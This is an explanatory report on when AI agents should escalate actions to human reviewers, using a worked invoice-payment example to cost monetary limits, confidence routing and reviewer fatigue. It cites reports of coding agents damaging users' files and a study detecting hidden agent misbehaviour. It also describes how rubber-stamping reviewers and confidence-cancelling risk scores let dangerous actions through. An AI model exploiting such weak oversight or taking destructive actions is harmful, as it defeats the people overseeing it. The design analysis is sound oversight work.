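A company also has to consider what happens if every machine uses the default at once. Other drivers can go around one stopped car with its hazard lights on, but several hundred stopped cars can close a district to ambulances. The default also has to work without communications, since a power outage that knocks out the traffic lights may also cut off the mobile network. A robotaxi therefore has to be able to find a place to pull over without remote help.

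### How often people approve

Even reviewers who have time may not look closely. One reason is alarm fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many alerts, most of them about nothing serious. Another is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has been reliable. Both get worse as agents improve, because reviewers who see fewer mistakes have less reason to expect one.

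Most of the recent figures come from coding agents, because many ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%, but also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. People evidently do object when a request requires some thought, though they may also reject a plan just to adjust it.

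A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most commands are harmless. If 1% of the invoices are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, and one who never reads them approves 100%. At that rate, a month of 100 large invoices has about a 37% chance of containing no errors, so a month without rejections wouldn't be unusual. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. A clerk who approves €20,000 invoices in four seconds is probably not checking them, but a clerk who takes longer may still be checking the wrong things.

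Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31 reports, the approval request didn't show what the user was approving. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. These are all reports of damage, so they don't show how often letting agents run without asking causes harm.

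People can keep supervising an agent after they turn off approvals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Watching and interrupting suits programming, where people can undo many mistakes, better than payments, where the money may be gone by the time anyone notices.

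*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. A company therefore shouldn't raise an agent's limit just because clerks have approved its last 500 payments. It first has to find out whether the clerks would have noticed a bad one.

### Planting known errors

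The most direct way to test reviewers is to insert errors on purpose and count how many they catch. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, which the software would never run. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode's checking model blocked 89% of the same commands.

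Anthropic's figures for the overlap between the two imply this breakdown:

| | Model blocked the command | Model allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 dangerous commands that the model missed, the testers caught only six. Using the model and the testers together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the model alone. At least in this setting, a tired person approving one request after another is a very weak backup.

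Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people, but the drop is large and consistent with fatigue.

A clerk who caught 13.6% of the errors in €20,000 invoices would barely exceed the break-even rate of 12.5%, and one who caught 5% would prevent only €10 of expected losses per €25 review. Clerks may well do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the comparison, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An earlier test of its checking model found that the model missed 17% of 52 risky actions from real sessions.

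The company can run a similar test by planting ten forged invoices a month among the 100 large ones. After five months it would have 50 results, at a cost of €1,250 in reviews. If clerks catch 25 of the 50, their true detection rate is probably between 36% and 64%. The payment software must recognise the planted invoices and refuse to pay them even if a clerk approves them. Planting some early in the day and others late would show whether clerks' attention fades.

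Planting errors also affects the catch rate being measured. Adding ten forgeries to the one that the company expects raises the share of large invoices that are wrong from about 1% to about 10%, and clerks who keep finding errors are likely to stay more alert. That alertness is useful, but the catch rate may fall once the test ends.

### When more reviews catch less

If reviewers' attention fades with each review, escalating more cases can let more errors through. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

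| Reviews before attention fades | Share of actions escalated that works best | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the system escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The pattern follows from assuming that reviewers tire this way, so it isn't evidence about real people. But it does show that a rule can send too many cases to a person even if each review costs nothing.

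*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses a more gradual curve, in which people improve as they warm up and then decline. In one version, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. The system considers how many cases a person has already reviewed when deciding whether to send another. It was more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance, but the reviewers were again simulated. The paper also cites a real case in which a radiologist made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 scans in a day, when the usual number was about 50.

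Lowering a review limit can increase losses if the extra work tires clerks and they catch fewer errors. In a fraud wave with an error rate of 3%, the company expects to lose €60,000 a month on its large invoices if nobody reviews them. If clerks catch half of the errors, they save €30,000 at a cost of €2,500. Lowering the limit to €1,000 adds 900 smaller invoices with expected losses of €54,000 and raises the total review cost to €25,000. If the heavier workload cuts the catch rate to 20%, clerks prevent €22,800 of losses, less than under the old limit. The lower limit is better than the old one only if clerks catch more than 46% of errors.

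The company can protect the large invoices by giving them to separate clerks who don't see the additional ones. It can also make each request easier to judge. IMDA advises keeping requests short and making the risk clear, and suggests asking for a written reason before high-risk decisions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, hypothesizes that previewing an action's effects leads to closer review and better decisions. For an invoice, the preview could show the new bank account next to the old one and the date of the change, so that the clerk doesn't have to search for them.

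## Combining these triggers with confidence-based routing

A monetary limit escalates the large invoices, including those the agent is wrongly sure about, but does not escalate the 9,000 small ones. Confidence-based routing can find some of the errors among those. A company can use both by escalating any invoice that meets either rule, and it can add more rules the same way. Each added rule gives the clerks more to review, so the company has to find out which rules are worth keeping.

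### Any one condition is enough

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives the usual combination as a formula. The agent escalates if

p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B,

where p is the agent's estimated chance of success, τ is the confidence threshold and B is the most it may spend alone. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes a similar pattern as common. The agent works alone until it meets a risk signal such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence.

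Suppose the invoice company escalates any invoice that is above €2,500 or that the agent processes with less than 95% confidence. A €20,000 invoice at 99.9% confidence goes to a clerk because of its amount, and a €200 invoice at 80% goes because of the low confidence. If escalation required both conditions, neither invoice would reach a clerk. Joining them with "or" ensures that every payment above €2,500 is escalated, whatever the model's confidence.

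The condition on irreversible actions needs a narrow definition. Most bank transfers are hard to reverse, so a literal reading would send all 10,000 invoices to clerks, which would cost far more than it saved. Bandara and colleagues apply their irreversibility rule this strictly, even to actions that appear to comply with every other rule. The invoice company could instead let the monetary limit govern payments and apply the irreversibility condition to actions whose harm has no clear price, such as deleting accounting records.

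The software also has to apply the rule when part of its setup is missing. Roitman's book includes a sample program in which a developer can mark a tool as requiring approval, but the program requests approval only if the developer has also supplied a function that contacts a reviewer. Without that function, the tool runs without approval, whereas a safer program would block it.

### Why a single risk score is weaker

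A company could combine the same signals in a weighted score. Suppose the score is

0.7 × (1 − confidence) + 0.3 × (amount / €20,000),

and clerks review every invoice that scores above 0.35. A €20,000 invoice scores 0.37 at 90% confidence, so a clerk sees it. At 99% confidence it scores 0.307 and goes out unreviewed. The high confidence has cancelled the high stakes, and a forger who can raise the agent's confidence can get the largest invoices through. The company could increase the weight on the amount until every €20,000 invoice scores above 0.35, but it would then have a monetary limit in a form that is harder to read.

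Sarker shows with an example how averaging can hide a missing control. Sarker rates an institution from 0 to 1 on six qualities, including human oversight, and deducts 10% for unresolved risk. If all six ratings are 0.9, the overall score is 0.81. If human oversight falls to zero, an ordinary average still gives 0.675. Sarker therefore multiplies the six ratings and takes the sixth root, which makes the score zero when any rating is zero. The change helps much less when a rating is just above zero. An institution rated 0.1 for human oversight and 0.9 for the other qualities would still score 0.56. A separate minimum for oversight would avoid this problem.

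A reviewer also learns very little from a score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends against merging factors such as consequence, reversibility and novelty into an unexplained risk score. These factors should instead set explicit limits on what goes to reviewers and appear in the evidence reviewers see. A clerk can tell what to check from "€20,000, new bank account" but not from "risk 0.37".

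A score that combines several signs is useful when each sign is only slightly worrying. An invoice for €2,400 at 95.5% confidence, from a supplier the company has paid only once, narrowly passes every separate condition, but the combination may deserve a review. The company can add the score as one more condition joined by "or", so that it can trigger a review but never prevent one. Sarker's routing policy works this way, and its ceiling on impact is one of the separate conditions.

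### The policies compared on the invoices

Suppose that, at every invoice size, confidence-based routing flags 5% of the invoices and these contain 60% of the errors. Suppose also that reviewers catch every error in the invoices they check. Using this routing alone, the company pays €12,500 for 500 reviews and loses 40% of the expected €56,000, or €22,400, to errors the routing misses. The total is €34,900 a month.

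If the company also sets a €2,500 limit, clerks review all 100 large invoices, which costs €2,500. Confidence-based routing flags 495 of the other 9,900, which costs €12,375. The smaller invoices have expected losses of €36,000, and the company still bears 40% of that, or €14,400. The total falls to €29,275.

| Policy | Reviews a month | Cost of reviews | Losses from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
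| No reviews | 0 | €0 | €56,000 | €56,000 |
| €2,500 limit alone | 100 | €2,500 | €36,000 | €38,500 |
| Confidence alone | 500 | €12,500 | €22,400 | €34,900 |
| Confidence and €2,500 limit | 595 | €14,875 | €14,400 | €29,275 |
| Confidence and €1,250 limit | 1,450 | €36,250 | €7,200 | €43,450 |

The €2,500 limit adds only 95 reviews, because confidence-based routing had already flagged five of the large invoices. Those reviews cost €2,375 and prevent €8,000 of losses. They would cost more than they save only if confidence-based routing already caught more than about 88% of the errors in large invoices. Lowering the limit to €1,250 adds another 855 reviews, which cost €21,375 but prevent €7,200 of losses.

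The company could have used the 95 extra reviews to raise the confidence threshold instead. The 500 invoices flagged for low confidence contain 60 errors, or 12%. If the next 95 had the same share, clerks would find about 11 more errors, worth roughly €6,400 at the average invoice size. That is less than the €8,000 found through the monetary limit, and because the agent's confidence is higher on these 95, they probably contain fewer than 11 errors.

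This comparison is somewhat unfair to confidence-based routing, because flagging 5% at every size ignores the amount at stake. The expected-cost rule would set a higher threshold for large invoices and a lower one for small ones. Reviewing the €200 invoices that confidence flags costs €11,250 and saves only €10,800. Skipping those reviews would lower the best total in the table slightly, to €28,825.

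Now suppose the error rate rises to 5% and confidence-based routing catches only 20% of the errors, perhaps because forgers have learned what makes the agent confident. The expected loss without reviews is then €280,000.

| Policy | Cost of reviews | Losses from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | €12,500 | 80% of €280,000 = €224,000 | €236,500 |
| Confidence and €2,500 limit | €14,875 | 80% of €180,000 = €144,000 | €158,875 |
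| Confidence and €500 limit | €36,250 | 80% of €90,000 = €72,000 | €108,250 |

The break-even amount at this error rate is €500, and a €500 limit escalates the same 1,000 invoices as the €1,250 limit that wasted money in an ordinary month. If the company couldn't tell the two kinds of month apart, it could keep the lower limit permanently. Compared with a €2,500 limit, that would cost €14,175 more in each ordinary month and save €50,625 in each bad one, so it would be worthwhile if more than about 22% of months were bad.

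Every policy becomes more expensive if clerks miss 30% of the errors they see. For the small and medium invoices in an ordinary month, confidence-based routing flags 60% of the errors and clerks catch 70% of those, or 42% of the total. The company therefore loses 58% of the €36,000 at risk on these invoices, or €20,880. It also loses 30% of the €20,000 at risk on the large invoices, or €6,000. With €14,875 for reviews, the policy with a €2,500 limit costs €41,755.

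| Policy | Ordinary month | Bad month |
|---|---|---|
| No reviews | €56,000 | €280,000 |
| Confidence alone | €44,980 | €253,300 |
| Confidence and €2,500 limit | €41,755 | €199,675 |
| Confidence and a limit that escalates 1,000 invoices | €58,090 | €170,650 |

The €2,500 limit is still best in an ordinary month, and the lower limit is still best in a bad one. But in an ordinary month the lower limit is now worse than having no reviews, and keeping it permanently would make sense only if more than about 36% of months were bad. A company that doesn't know how many errors its clerks catch should therefore be more cautious about lowering a limit.

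### What published guidance recommends

IMDA suggests human approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or doing something that may create legal liability; irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data; and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may also set their own approval limits, for example on the size of a purchase.

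OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* names two main triggers for escalation. An agent should escalate when it exceeds a set number of retries or actions, such as after repeatedly failing to understand a customer. It should also escalate sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". This means the company's confidence in the agent, not the agent's confidence in a particular answer. The guide also suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change data, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved.

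Amazon Web Services (AWS) sorts actions into three tiers in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones go ahead while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. The middle tier isn't escalation, because it only notifies an operator. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* adds signals that vary by request, such as the time of day, the frequency of requests and recent anomalies. It recommends assigning tiers by fixed rules, because a language model that reads the same hostile text as the agent could be misled into choosing a lower tier.

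All three organisations therefore recommend triggers based on stakes and reversibility, and none lists low model confidence among its main triggers. They also share the problem with irreversible actions, because a company that followed their examples literally would review every €200 invoice. IMDA and OpenAI both give payments as an example of an action that needs approval, and AWS puts financial transactions in its higher-risk group. Elsewhere, IMDA describes a looser arrangement in which a person approves only payments above a set amount, which is more practical for a company with 10,000 invoices.

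IMDA's guidance mentions the confidence score as information that a company might show the reviewer. This could undermine a monetary limit, because a clerk who sees "99.9% confident" beside a €20,000 invoice might approve it because of the score. Jarmak describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which 199 people used an AI's advice. Features that made people think before accepting the advice reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it, and people liked the most effective ones least. As a simple version, the company could hide the score until the clerk has made a first decision.

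Standing approvals can also weaken the combined rule. If a clerk approves a type of payment once and the software then lets similar payments through, those payments bypass every other condition. AWS advises companies to restrict each standing approval to a specific command, resource or set of parameters, and to exclude the riskiest actions or require renewed approval for them. In one of IMDA's case studies, Tencent's coding agent asks for approval again if a command looks suspicious, even when it matches a pattern the user has already approved. For invoices, a standing approval could cover a €3,000 monthly rent payment to one landlord's existing account, but lapse if the account or the amount changes.

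None of this guidance gives figures for how many errors the recommended triggers caught or missed. In IMDA's case study, the automation company Dayos rated each type of IT request by the severity of a mistake, whether it could be undone and whether human review was practical. An agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in software licences. It also audits a selection of the automated requests every two weeks, which could provide an error rate, but the case study doesn't include one.

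The best available comparison comes from a test of hidden misbehaviour by AI agents, in which Jarmak, Kale and colleagues found in 2025 that sending only suspicious cases to people raised the detection rate by about 15%, compared with human oversight of everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This supports targeted review, but software monitors chose the cases by looking for suspicious behaviour, so it isn't evidence for fixed monetary limits.

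### An AI and two levels of reviewer in Nigeria

*Neutralizing Structural Inequality in the Nigerian FinTech Sector* (Said, 2026) simulates a system that combines confidence with other triggers. The system looks for fraud in payments through local operators, who use card terminals to provide banking to people without easy access to a branch. An AI decides most cases, an analyst handles uncertain ones and a supervisor handles the most serious. Said assumes that a missed fraud costs ten times as much as a review, so the expected-cost rule gives a confidence threshold of 90%.

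New and blacklisted accounts go straight to the supervisor. Payments also go there when the model can't narrow its prediction to a single answer, so this route depends partly on confidence. Rural payments get separate treatment because poor mobile connections cause timeouts and repeated attempts, which can look like fraud. If the model is uncertain about a rural payment, the system first asks for verification such as a one-time passcode, then sends the payment to the analyst if the doubt remains.

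The analyst can handle at most 15% of payments. As the caseload approaches that limit, the software adds a growing amount, called a shadow price, to the AI's confidence in uncertain urban cases. With a shadow price of 0.06, a payment at 85% confidence counts as 91% and clears the threshold, so the AI decides it alone. Rural payments are exempt, so when the analyst is busy, the system drops some confidence-based escalations but keeps the rural ones.

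The supervisor can review at most 2% of payments. If that capacity runs out, the system refuses payments that need review. Refusing is a cautious default for a blacklisted account, but it works against Said's aim of keeping people from being shut out of the financial system, because the system could refuse a legitimate new customer just for arriving at a busy time.

In a test on 25,000 payments, people handled 7.2% of the cases.

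| | AI alone | AI with analyst and supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud found | 66.4% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy on rural payments | 78.5% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy on other payments | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| Average wait for rural payments | None | 15 minutes |
| Average wait for urban payments | None | 2.6 minutes |

The system detected more fraud but also raised more false alarms. If the test data had the same fraud rate as the whole sample, the percentages imply that legitimate payments wrongly treated as fraud rose from about 13 to about 50. That is still a small share of 25,000, and the system found around 500 more frauds.

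However, these results depend on simulated people. Said assumes that the analyst is very accurate on rural payments and less accurate under a heavy workload, so some of the improvement comes from that assumption. The payments are synthetic too, and Said raised the fraud rate to 8.21%, which makes each review more likely to find fraud. Said also compares the system with an AI that never escalates. Testing the special rules for accounts and rural payments would require comparing the system with confidence-based routing alone, using the same number of reviews.

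### Measuring what each rule adds

A company can learn more from its own records if they show every rule that applied to each invoice. In most programming languages, software that checks conditions joined by "or" stops at the first true one. If it checks the amount first and flags a €20,000 invoice, it will never record whether the invoice would also have been flagged for low confidence. The company should therefore run every rule on every invoice, even after one has triggered a review.

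With such records, it can count the errors that each rule found alone. In an ordinary year, with a €2,500 limit and reviewers who catch every error, the invoice company would expect these results:

| Why a clerk reviewed the invoice | Reviews a year | Errors found | Losses prevented | Cost of reviews | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both the limit and confidence | 60 | 7.2 | €144,000 | €1,500 | €142,500 |
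| The limit only | 1,140 | 4.8 | €96,000 | €28,500 | €67,500 |
| Confidence only, €2,000 invoice | 540 | 64.8 | €129,600 | €13,500 | €116,100 |
| Confidence only, €200 invoice | 5,400 | 648 | €129,600 | €135,000 | −€5,400 |

The limit adds €67,500 a year, not counting the errors in the top row, which confidence-based routing would have caught anyway. The limit saves money even though only 0.4% of the reviews that it alone triggers find an error. Reviews of the €200 invoices flagged for low confidence lose money, although 12% of them find one. A manager who looked only at the share of reviews that find an error would therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

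The company also needs more than one quarter of data to decide whether to drop the limit. It expects fewer than five errors a year that only the limit would catch, so there is about a 30% chance of finding none in a given quarter.

When two rules catch the same errors, each can look useless. Suppose the company escalates both first payments to new suppliers and payments to new bank accounts, and every forgery it catches triggers both rules. Neither rule then catches a forgery that the other misses, but removing both would let all the forgeries through. The company should remove one rule, recount the errors that only the other catches, and only then decide whether to keep it.

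When the agent itself escalates a case, it is also useful to record the reason. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a system in which agents categorize their reasons for declining to act, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit on their authority. A high rate of such cases may point to a missing tool, an unclear policy or a badly set limit. If most of the invoice agent's escalations concern missing purchase orders, giving the agent access to the ordering system might help more than adding another clerk.

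These records don't include the errors that every rule missed. To detect those, clerks have to review a random sample of the invoices that would otherwise go out unreviewed. With the €2,500 limit and confidence-based routing, about 9,405 invoices a month fall into this group. About 0.4% of them are wrong in an ordinary month, and about 4.2% in the bad month from the earlier example. A sample of 200 would cost €5,000 to review and contain about one error in the ordinary month and eight in the bad one. If the company treated four or more errors as a warning, it would have about a 1% chance of a false alarm in an ordinary month and a 97% chance of noticing a bad one.

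A simple random sample of 200 invoices would include only about 18 of the €2,000 invoices, where each error costs ten times as much as on a €200 invoice. Jarmak suggests sampling more heavily from groups where the checks are likely to fail, then weighting the results to match the real mix of cases. Suppose the company checks 100 invoices of each size and finds one error among the €200 invoices and three among the €2,000 ones. The unweighted error rate is 2%, but the weighted rate is about 1.2% because small invoices are ten times as common. The expected losses are €17,100 on the small invoices and €51,300 on the larger ones, so another rule would help most on the larger invoices.

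The company can test a new rule before it creates any work for the clerks. The software records which invoices the rule would have escalated, while the existing rules stay in force. Sarker recommends this kind of trial, known as shadow mode, along with tests on past decisions. Past records include only the errors that somebody noticed, so a rule designed to find a new type of forgery may look worthless if nobody has discovered those forgeries yet.

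### Rules that nobody removes

An obvious objection to joining rules with "or" is that each new rule can only add reviews. After every costly mistake somebody proposes another trigger, and, as with fraud warnings, nobody wants to be blamed for removing one. If the company had ten rules that each independently flagged 2% of invoices, together they would escalate about 18%. Those reviews would cost around €45,700 a month, which is most of the €56,000 the company would lose without any reviews.

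The objection is a good reason to decide how a rule will end before introducing it. Each rule could have a named owner, a date for its next assessment and a minimum net saving. The monetary limit might end after the two years of error-free reviews that the company needs before it can trust the agent's confidence on €20,000 invoices. OpenAI's guide also allows for relaxing human oversight of high-risk actions, but doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. AWS recommends adjusting the tiers when the records suggest that reviewers are tired or the process is inefficient.

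Evidence that an agent handles one type of action well shouldn't count towards giving it authority over another. Thousands of correct payments, for example, don't show whether it should sign contracts. Jarmak recommends increasing an agent's authority one step at a time within each type of action, and keeping some approval requirements permanently.

A rule that catches few errors may still be worth keeping, because some rules guard against rare events. If the company escalates every contract with unlimited liability and receives three a year, the reviews cost €75 a year at the usual rate. Ten years of reviews that find nothing would cost €750, and a single bad contract could cost far more. The rules to question first are those that create a lot of work, such as the confidence flags on €200 invoices, which cost €135,000 a year.

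If the company dropped those flags completely, it couldn't tell whether they had become useful again. Instead, the software could keep recording them and clerks could review one in twenty. These 270 reviews a year would cost €6,750 and prevent about €6,480 of losses, for a net cost of about €270. If the share of errors rose clearly above the break-even rate of 12.5%, the company would have reason to bring the rule back.
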